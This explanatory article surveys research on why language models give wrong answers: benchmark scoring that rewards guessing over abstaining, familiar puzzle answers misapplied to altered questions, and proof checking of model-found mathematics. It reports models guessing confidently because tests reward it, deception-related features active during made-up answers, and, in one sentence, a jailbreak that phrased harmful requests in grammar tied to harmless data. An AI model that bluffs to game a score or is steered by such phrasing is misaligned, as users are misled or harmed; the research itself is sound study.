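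But a low singleton rate does not guarantee correct answers. Models have often invented references, even though most publications appear in several places, such as journals, reference lists and authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model may therefore lack a fact that appeared several times in its training text.

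### Why these errors are avoidable

A model can avoid the minimum error rate by abstaining. If the training text would give a date for every unlisted birthday and the model always says "I don't know", its answers no longer match the text. On those questions δ rises to 1, the minimum disappears, and the model makes no errors. The model is miscalibrated only in the theorem's sense, and its stated confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly.

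Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough. A calibrated model would abstain on a kind of question as often as the text does, and guess the rest of the time. To avoid guessing, it would have to abstain more often than the text does on questions it cannot answer, and next-token prediction does not train it to do that.

Post-training can give a model a reason to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues say that it could in principle reduce wrong guesses to zero. To show that error-free systems are possible, they describe a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of limited use. Abstaining also doesn't require a large model. A small model that knows no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows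 enough to answer.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Most benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, scores 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring abstention is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

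"Why Language Models Hallucinate" found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors, because a response that fails to help the user may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with factual errors may earn 5 or 6.

The group showed the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. With those instructions,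 GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models, training data and methods, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that ranking models by accuracy helps guessing persist. This argument from incentives is plausible, but the group did not train models under different scoring systems to test whether the models would learn to guess less.

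### Scoring rules that make abstention worthwhile

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is:

q − L(1 − q) = q(1 + L) − L

This is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). When L is 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2, or 0.2, so the model should give it. An answer with a 60% chance has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4, or −0.6, so the model should abstain. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. Giving partial credit for abstention has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 of a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering has the higher expected score only if the chance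 of being right is above 75%.

Penalties of this kind are old, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, so that a model can take more risks when the penalty for an error is small and fewer when it is large.

To test the proposal, they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions in February 2026. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a consistency check, in which the model answered a question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows each result without the check and then with it. The shares of wrong answers were calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

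| Model | Correct, rule not stated | Wrong, rule not stated | Score, rule stated, no penalty | Score, rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

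Without a stated rule, the check removed many errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including 3 and 9.

The small gains with no penalty came from having the model choose the better of its two answers, which the researchers did because abstaining would earn nothing. The check also beat the ordinary answers under an unstated penalty of 1, so the model doesn't need to be told the penalty for the check to help. Stating the penalty in the question also lets a model adjust its behaviour, and it raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18.

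The models did not adjust enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three-quarters of their answers were right, even though answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above three-quarters.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. Users can add one to their prompts, but a model that abstains well when the penalty is stated may still guess in an ordinary conversation.

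### Guesses or malfunctions

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares a model's made-up answers to a pupil's guesses in an exam. It rejects the term "hallucination", which suggests that something has gone wrong inside the model. If "John Smith" were the right answer to one history question in 10,000 and wrong answers carried no penalty, a pupil would gain by writing it whenever stuck. Most people would be too embarrassed to do so, but a model's training includes no such deterrent. On this view, a model guesses because training rewarded guessing, and what needs explaining is why it ever abstains.

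This account fits right-or-wrong tests better than it fits next-token prediction, which penalises overconfident guesses. Suppose a model gives each of the 365 possible birthdays the same probability. Its training penalty is ln 365, or about 5.9. If it instead puts 90% on one date picked at random and spreads the rest evenly, its average penalty is about 8.2. Next-token prediction therefore favours probabilities that reflect the model's uncertainty, but the reader sees only the one date the software picks.

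The SimpleQA results support the comparison with a pupil in one respect. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when instructed to guess, so it was responding to the scoring rule rather than producing falsehoods blindly. But the negative scores at higher penalties suggest that models also misjudge their chances of being right, and incentives alone may not explain that.

The blog post also says that features related to deception become active inside a model while it produces such an answer. The post still describes the model as guessing rather than lying, because the model has no better answer to conceal.

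### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and abstains on 16, its rate is 24/40, or 60%. But only 24 of the 84 answers it gave, or 29%, are wrong, so the rate is not the chance that a given answer is false.

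In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can evidently answer more questions correctly than almost all others and still guess on most of the questions it can't answer.

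The choice of score also changes the ranking, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October, at 68%. But the benchmark's main score penalises wrong answers and not abstentions, and on it Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54 points and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) also listed the benchmark among those that Carbon led.

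Guessing rates as far apart as 4% and 59% strongly suggest that language models do not have to guess. The rates are less useful for comparing how well two models recognise what they do not know, because each rate covers only the questions that model failed to answer correctly, and these differ between models. The benchmark also counts every wrong answer as a guess, even if the model learned the error from its training text.

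### Wrong answers on well-covered subjects

The theory does not cover errors of that last kind. A myth that thousands of pages repeat has a singleton rate of almost zero, so the result for rare facts sets no minimum error rate for it. The theorems also assume error-free training text, which would not contain the myth. The researchers expect the mistakes in real text to raise error rates above their minimum. They list false statements in the training text as a separate cause of error but do not analyse it mathematically.

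*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, treated any statement that could occur in the source documents as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, so repeating one of Wikipedia's mistakes does not count as hallucinating.

The theory best explains answers that vary between attempts, like the three wrong birthdays from DeepSeek-V3. A missing fact is an unlikely cause when a model gives the same wrong answer every time on a subject that thousands of documents cover. On an obscure subject, though, the results of Huang and colleagues suggest that a repeated answer may still be a guess.

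The consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment could not catch errors that the model repeated, whatever their cause. After the check, wrong answers remained on 9% to 20% of the questions, and the model had classified each of these answers as consistent with its second attempt.

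## Familiar answers given to unfamiliar questions

A model can give a wrong answer on a well-covered subject, even if every document about it is correct, when those documents answer a slightly different question. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a test by the blogger Nikhil Anand, who told OpenAI's GPT-4o that a dead cat goes into a box with a nuclear isotope and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o replied "50%", the usual answer to Schrödinger's thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

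Next-token prediction encourages this kind of error. Most of the words in Anand's question also occur in discussions of Schrödinger's cat, where the answer is usually 50%. The word "dead" should change the answer, but hardly any documents contain an example where it does, so training barely penalizes a model for giving the word too little weight.

Collins and Thorne call the effect overshadowing, because the large amount of text about an old problem dominates the response to a new one. In Anand's second example, a farmer and a goat must cross a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one animal, so one crossing is enough. GPT-4o gave a plan with return trips, as in the well-known puzzle where the farmer also has a wolf and a cabbage. A missing fact can't plausibly explain the answer in either example.

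### A Monty Hall problem with the answer reversed

In the standard Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to swap door A for the remaining one. The contestant should accept. Door A had a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, and the host's move does not change that, because there is always a goat to show. The other two doors had a combined 2/3 chance, and the host has ruled one of them out, so the remaining door has a 2/3 chance.

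The familiar answer to the Monty Hall problem, which is to switch doors, depends on what the host does and what the contestant wants. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) includes a version in which the host opens no door and only asks whether the contestant would rather have door 2. Each door still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the prize, so switching doesn't improve the odds.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, wrote a version of the Monty Hall problem in which switching is a mistake. One door hides a car and the other two hide sheep. The contestant wants one of the sheep, the "golden sheep", more than the car because its billionaire owner will pay a great deal to get it back. The contestant can recognise it, but the host cannot tell the two sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host chooses at random among the other doors that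 hide a sheep and opens one, revealing the ordinary sheep.

The contestant's door was equally likely to hide any of the three prizes. The table shows how often each case leads to what the contestant has just seen.

| Behind the contestant's door | Chance at the start | Chance that the host then reveals the ordinary sheep | Chance of both | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Switch |
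| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Stay |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

If the contestant has picked the car, both other doors hide sheep, and the host reveals the ordinary one half the time. If the contestant has picked the golden sheep, the host can reveal only the ordinary one. The host therefore reveals the ordinary sheep with probability 1/6 + 1/3, or 1/2. Given that reveal, staying wins the golden sheep with probability (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3, and switching wins it with probability 1/3.

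Several models answered that the contestant should switch. Avena and colleagues suggest that they retrieved the famous solution because the story looked so similar.

The group tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and ran every problem four times in each setup. The average score was 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems. The second set may be harder, so this gap alone does not show that familiar text caused the errors. A more informative test compared classic paradoxes with rewritten versions that kept the mathematics but changed the story. The models were almost perfect on the classics, except for Simpson's paradox, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average on the rewritten versions. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original paradox, so the test may understate how much they rely on familiar wording.

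### Probable answers and familiar grammar

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) had already argued more generally that a model's accuracy depends on how probable the task, the input and the correct answer are in text, even when probability should make no difference. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher, which only requires applying a fixed rule. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words, but 13% when it was an improbable one.

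The grammar of a question can also trigger a familiar answer. In *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe describes an MIT study led by Chantal Shaib and Vinith Suriyakumar. The researchers found that models link sentence patterns to topics. If many questions about countries have the same grammar as "Where is Paris located?", a model may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same grammar.

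To test this, the researchers built training data in which each subject appeared with only one sentence pattern. They then replaced the words in the questions with synonyms, antonyms or random words but kept the grammar. The models often still gave the original answer, even when the question had become meaningless. When the researchers changed a question's grammar but kept its meaning, the models often got it wrong. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama, which had ordinary training, showed the same weakness.

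The models' failures on clear questions with unfamiliar grammar are stronger evidence of a shortcut than the answer "France" to a garbled question, which could be a charitable guess at what the user meant. The team also got models to produce harmful content by phrasing requests in a pattern the models associated with harmless data. It had not yet studied reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

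### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the days of the week are enough to explain it.

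The researchers put all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and gave six questions each to 100 people.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, and 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and took most of the altered riddles literally.

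A memory test links these errors to familiar text. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. Models did better on riddles they remembered well, but worse on the altered versions of those riddles. A general weakness at reasoning would have lowered both scores.

It may be reasonable to expect a trick in a question that looks like a riddle, especially one that ends with "How is this possible?" Fascendini and colleagues accept that this could count as rational inference from past text, but point out that the models still did not check whether the question needed a trick. People given the same wording usually answered literally. The comparison between people and models is less fair on the original riddles, because the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while most of the riddles were probably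 in the models' training data. None of the nine models used extended reasoning.

### Everyday questions with an unstated condition

A familiar answer can also come from ordinary advice. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Many chatbots recommended walking, which is good advice for most errands over that distance.

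*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a test by Felix Wunderlich of the software company Opper, who asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash. In ten attempts each, five models always chose driving and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% chose driving. The models' wrong answers typically described walking as efficient and good for the environment. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on a first attempt, but the reason it gave was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a short drive. In ten later attempts, it gave the same reason but recommended walking every time.

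The models that failed may have had the relevant knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 attempts with a bare prompt but passed 85% of attempts when the instructions made it set out the situation and the task before answering. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same instructions worked in all 100 attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in at most 30% of attempts when they were part of a long prompt from a commercial product.

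Both of those experiments used a single question. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100, including one about whether to search online for help or phone the internet provider when the connection is down. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did best, at 80.3%, while GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Questions of the car wash type were among the hardest, and eight models averaged 40% on them. Tang designed the questions to be trivially easy for people but did not formally test them on people. Some may be harder than they look, since more than a quarter of Wunderlich's respondents chose walking.

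*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as a plan to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request included numbers that invited a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to carry out the request 54.8% of the time, the highest rate among 12 models. GPT-5.5 came second with 45.5%. The researchers had revised the requests until a strong model failed on them, so these figures do not estimate how often models fail this way in ordinary use.

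The group also took cases in which a model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked four models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. The models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases, which supports the idea that the task had suppressed knowledge they possessed. However, the researchers chose only cases where a model had already shown some awareness of the problem, so the result is much weaker evidence about requests where a model noticed nothing, which made up 31.1% of the total even for Claude Opus 4.7.

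### Answers that survive when the condition disappears

A model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash may correctly say "drive" because the car must be there, or because it tends to choose driving in general. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *The Model Says Walk* by writing questions in pairs. In one version, an unstated condition rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit removes that condition, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They used 100 pairs on which human raters had agreed, and fixed the wording before testing any model on them.

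A model that applies the condition correctly should choose the cautious option in the first version and the tempting one in the second. The table shows how often models chose the cautious option in each version. The last column is the difference between the two rates, calculated before rounding. It is 100 points for a perfect model and zero for one that always gives the same answer.

| | Condition applies | Condition removed | Difference |
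|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

The raters' result is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions. Still, nine of the ten models had a smaller difference than the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, so it would have received full marks on an ordinary test of trick questions, but it often applied a condition that had been removed.

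Questions in which an object must be at the destination remained the hardest. The ten models chose the correct option 73% of the time on these questions, compared with 92% to 100% on other kinds. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

The group also used the output probabilities of seven open-weight models to measure how strongly each preferred walking as the distance to the car wash rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and repeated the test for a trip to a coffee shop. A model that fully applied the condition would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. In all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and was lower by a roughly constant amount for the car wash. Six of the models preferred walking to the car wash at 100 metres and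 switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The purpose of the trip affected their answers, but over short distances it had less influence than the distance.

### Patched examples or better reasoning

Collins and Thorne argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people discuss the puzzles that models get wrong. In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a Monty Hall problem with glass doors. ChatGPT recommended switching even though the contestant could see the car. About a year later, models answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suggest that discussion of Fraser's puzzle had entered the training text, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand.

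The researchers wrote a puzzle that nobody had discussed before, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the Monty Hall game. In April 2025 they gave it to 20 models, and all 20 advised the contestant to switch, which is the answer to the original puzzle. They also explained the original to a group of people and then asked them the new question. All ten people whose answers they kept considered that a survivor might prefer a goat to a car. In that case the contestant should stay, because the first box has a 2/3 chance of hiding a goat. One person chose the box that the host had already opened to show a goat.

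This is weaker evidence of a blind spot than the golden sheep problem, where the contestant's goal is explicit and several models still recommended switching. Here the prompt does not say what the contestant wants, and switching is still right for someone who wants the car. People who had just heard the standard version may also have looked for a reason for the change. The researchers discarded four of the 14 replies, including a bare "yes" that matched the models' answer.

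Collins and Thorne expect models to handle the apocalypse puzzle differently within a year or two of its publication. That would not settle the matter, since better reasoning would also improve a model's answers. Collins also tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne call this success a puzzle, and their account does not easily explain it.

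Wunderlich published the car wash test on 19 February 2026, four days after the post that made the question famous, so the five models that always passed could hardly have learned the answer from that discussion. Some of them may just tend to recommend driving, and a single question cannot rule that out.

The opposing view is that longer reasoning removes most of these errors. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) reports supporting evidence from single attempts in May 2026. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in identical words, with extended reasoning off, and all but GPT-5.4 recommended driving with it on. In the probability tests by Avena and colleagues, models also generally did better on the counterintuitive problems with step-by-step reasoning, and the best, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84%.

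Extended reasoning helps less on broader tests of everyday questions. In Tang's benchmark, it added about 3 percentage points to the scores of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered their scores on some types of question, although each type had only five questions. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, and the gap between each model's scores on the paired versions changed by slightly more than one point at most, though some of the models may already have been reasoning at length by default. Reasoning can also lead back to the familiar answer. In April 2026, Horrocks recorded DeepSeek R1 working out that the car had to be at the car wash, then treating the question as a riddle and recommending walking. An updated version of the model passed in May.

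Longer reasoning helps, but the results up to July 2026 do not show that it removes most of these errors. They also do not cover models released since then.

People fall for similar traps, as the Moses question and the car wash survey both show. A human error rate can show that an easy-looking question is not easy, but it does not explain why a model fails, and people and models had opposite difficulties with the riddles.

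Questions written after a model's release can help show whether successive models reason better or have merely been given the answers to published puzzles, by developers or through new training text. In either case, the models should improve on the published puzzles, but only better reasoning should improve their results on new puzzles with the same structure. Researchers would need to keep the new questions private, give them to several generations of models with comparable reasoning settings, and include versions in which the familiar answer is correct. Without such versions, a model that had only learned to suspect a trick would appear to reason better.

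Existing tests meet only some of these conditions. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% on Tang's benchmark, 31 points more than GPT-4o. The benchmark appeared in the same month as GPT-5.4, so leaked questions probably don't explain the improvement. But Tang based the question types on failures that others had already published, and newer models may have learned from those.

The paired questions suggest the truth lies between the two accounts. In all 100 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly when a hidden condition applied, far more than a patch for one famous puzzle could achieve. But when the condition was removed, it chose the cautious option almost twice as often as the human raters did, so part of what it had learned may be a habit of expecting a hidden condition.

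## Questions whose answer no text states

On the car wash and golden sheep questions, models gave familiar answers that did not fit. For other questions, the training text contains no answer because nobody has worked one out. A model may still succeed by combining facts from different documents, or by trying many answers and testing them. Neither method works if the answer depends on something nobody has observed.

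The mathematical results of 2026 refute the claim, made by some researchers, that language models cannot go beyond their training text. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), for example, argue in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that a model cannot produce valid scientific data for a task that lies outside the range of its training examples, needs causal reasoning that its learned statistical patterns do not contain, or concerns something later than its newest training document. They attribute this limit to the models' basic design and conclude that better prompts cannot remove it. A weaker claim holds up better for subjects in which nobody can check the answer.

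### Facts scattered over many texts

Abreu and colleagues used their artificial world to test whether a model can join two facts when no single writer knew both. One question was which award the screenwriter of a fictional work called "Glyndor Aetheralis" received. If one writer knows only who wrote the screenplay and another knows only that person's awards, neither can answer the question, so no text states the answer.

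The world contained about 54,500 facts across 5,000 topics. In this test, each writer knew one topic and never stated anything false. The researchers trained the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They also gave it up to 80,000 sentences that joined two facts from the same topic, so that it could learn how two-fact questions work. Each of the almost 65,000 test questions needed facts from two different topics.

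With all 80,000 examples, the model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with a 20% baseline from shortcuts such as always naming the most common answer of the right type. The model recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, so its errors came mainly from failing to combine them.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of joined examples in the training text. Stating the single facts in more varied wording raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, but rewording the joined examples had no effect. Training the model to write down the intermediate step helped most, raising accuracy to over 60%. Once the model has written the screenwriter's name, it only has to recall that person's award, which the training text states.

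Abreu and colleagues explain why joined examples help by comparing two ways of storing them. A model could memorise each of D joined examples separately, which takes D entries. It could also store the F single facts once and learn a rule for joining them, which takes at most F + c entries, where c is the number of entries the rule needs. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should learn the rule once D is at least F + c. In this experiment D was 80,000 and F was 54,500, so learning the rule was the simpler solution unless the rule needed more than 25,500 entries. The model still failed on two-thirds of the questions. Either a real network needs many entries to store the rule, or training favours simple solutions less than this explanation requires.

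Larger models have connected distant facts in real research. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A rescaled square grid gives a number that grows only slightly faster than n, and for decades most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do much better. The model proved that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

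The proof relies on algebraic number theory, which studies factorisation in number systems larger than the integers. Specialists knew these tools well but were surprised that they applied to a problem in plane geometry. The training text probably contained the tools and the problem, but not the connection between them. Another OpenAI proof extended a researcher's earlier work. That researcher's post, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, similarly describes some of the proof's techniques as probably known "in some collective fashion" to specialists in two other fields.

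Published successes do not show how often a model misses such a connection. OpenAI solved ten open problems in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying afterward that the company had also tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each.

### Answers that a search can find and a computer can check

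In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that nobody has written before. This has made it possible to show that a model was right when most experts expected a different answer.

One such result concerns the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers. For tables with n rows and n columns, the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 others had lowered the power to about 2.371. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the result has n² entries.

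Many researchers expected ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to be exactly 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in that answer, although he saw no strong argument for it.

OpenAI's models proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is 9/4. In October 2026 the company published a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Several researchers have since proved this bound in other ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives a specific method that achieves it. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better. If a faster method existed, it could be used repeatedly to shrink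 networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows. If n is 10,000, then n² is 100 million, n^2.25 is a billion and n³ is a trillion.

A model that only repeated the prevailing expectation would have answered 2. By contrast, most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, so the texts favoured the right answer but contained no proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude.

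### What a proof checker adds

Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel must accept every proof. Breitner, in *Riemann con leche* (2026), advises users to also run several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

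These programs accept a claim if every step in its proof holds and reject it if any step fails, no matter how many or how few documents support the claim.

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c if n is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all zero. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempted proof.

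A more serious problem is a valid proof of something other than a paper's main result. The same post examines a large collection of mathematics that OpenAI released in October. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Three other papers had no Lean code, and OpenAI withdrew them because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a checker catches.

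The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed the relevant tests within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the release that two independently written checkers accepted the full proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

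### Training on tasks with checkable answers

A checker can help both when someone uses a model and when a developer trains one. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a problem independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being a valid proof. Then 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one valid proof, which the checker will find. A vote would ignore that proof if the failed attempts agreed on another answer. Large searches of this kind are now possible. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI used 10,000 agents to find a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians checked that result in Lean too.

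During training, a developer can reward the attempts that the checker accepts. A common form of reinforcement learning balances this reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of an attempt y is:

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose valid attempts earn 1, others earn 0, and β is 0.2. The reward then multiplies the weight of each valid attempt by e⁵, or about 148. If valid attempts started with a total probability of 1%, it rises to 0.01 × 148 / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99), or about 60%. Next-token prediction would have left it at 1% if that was their share of the text.

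This method works only if at least one of the sampled attempts is valid. Otherwise they all receive the same reward, and training does not favor any of them. Developers can start with easier problems, but the model may remain unable to answer some questions.

Training on proofs alone does not explain the mathematical results. OpenAI says the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture is a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked that proof by reading it, so people as well as computers can check such results.

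### Events and experiments that nobody has seen

The result of a future election cannot be deduced from the training text the way a proof can be built from what mathematicians already accept. But the text describes how similar events turned out, which can help a model estimate the odds.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

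| | All 568 questions | 414 questions after removing likely leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 |
| Metaculus forecasters, combined | 0.084 | 0.100 |

The second column matters because some questions were settled before the models' training ended, so the models could have read the outcomes. Spiro removed every question on which all three models were correct and more than 95% confident. On the remaining questions, two of the models did barely better than always answering 50%. This filter probably makes the models look worse than they are, because it removes only questions they got right, including easy ones whose outcomes they had not read.

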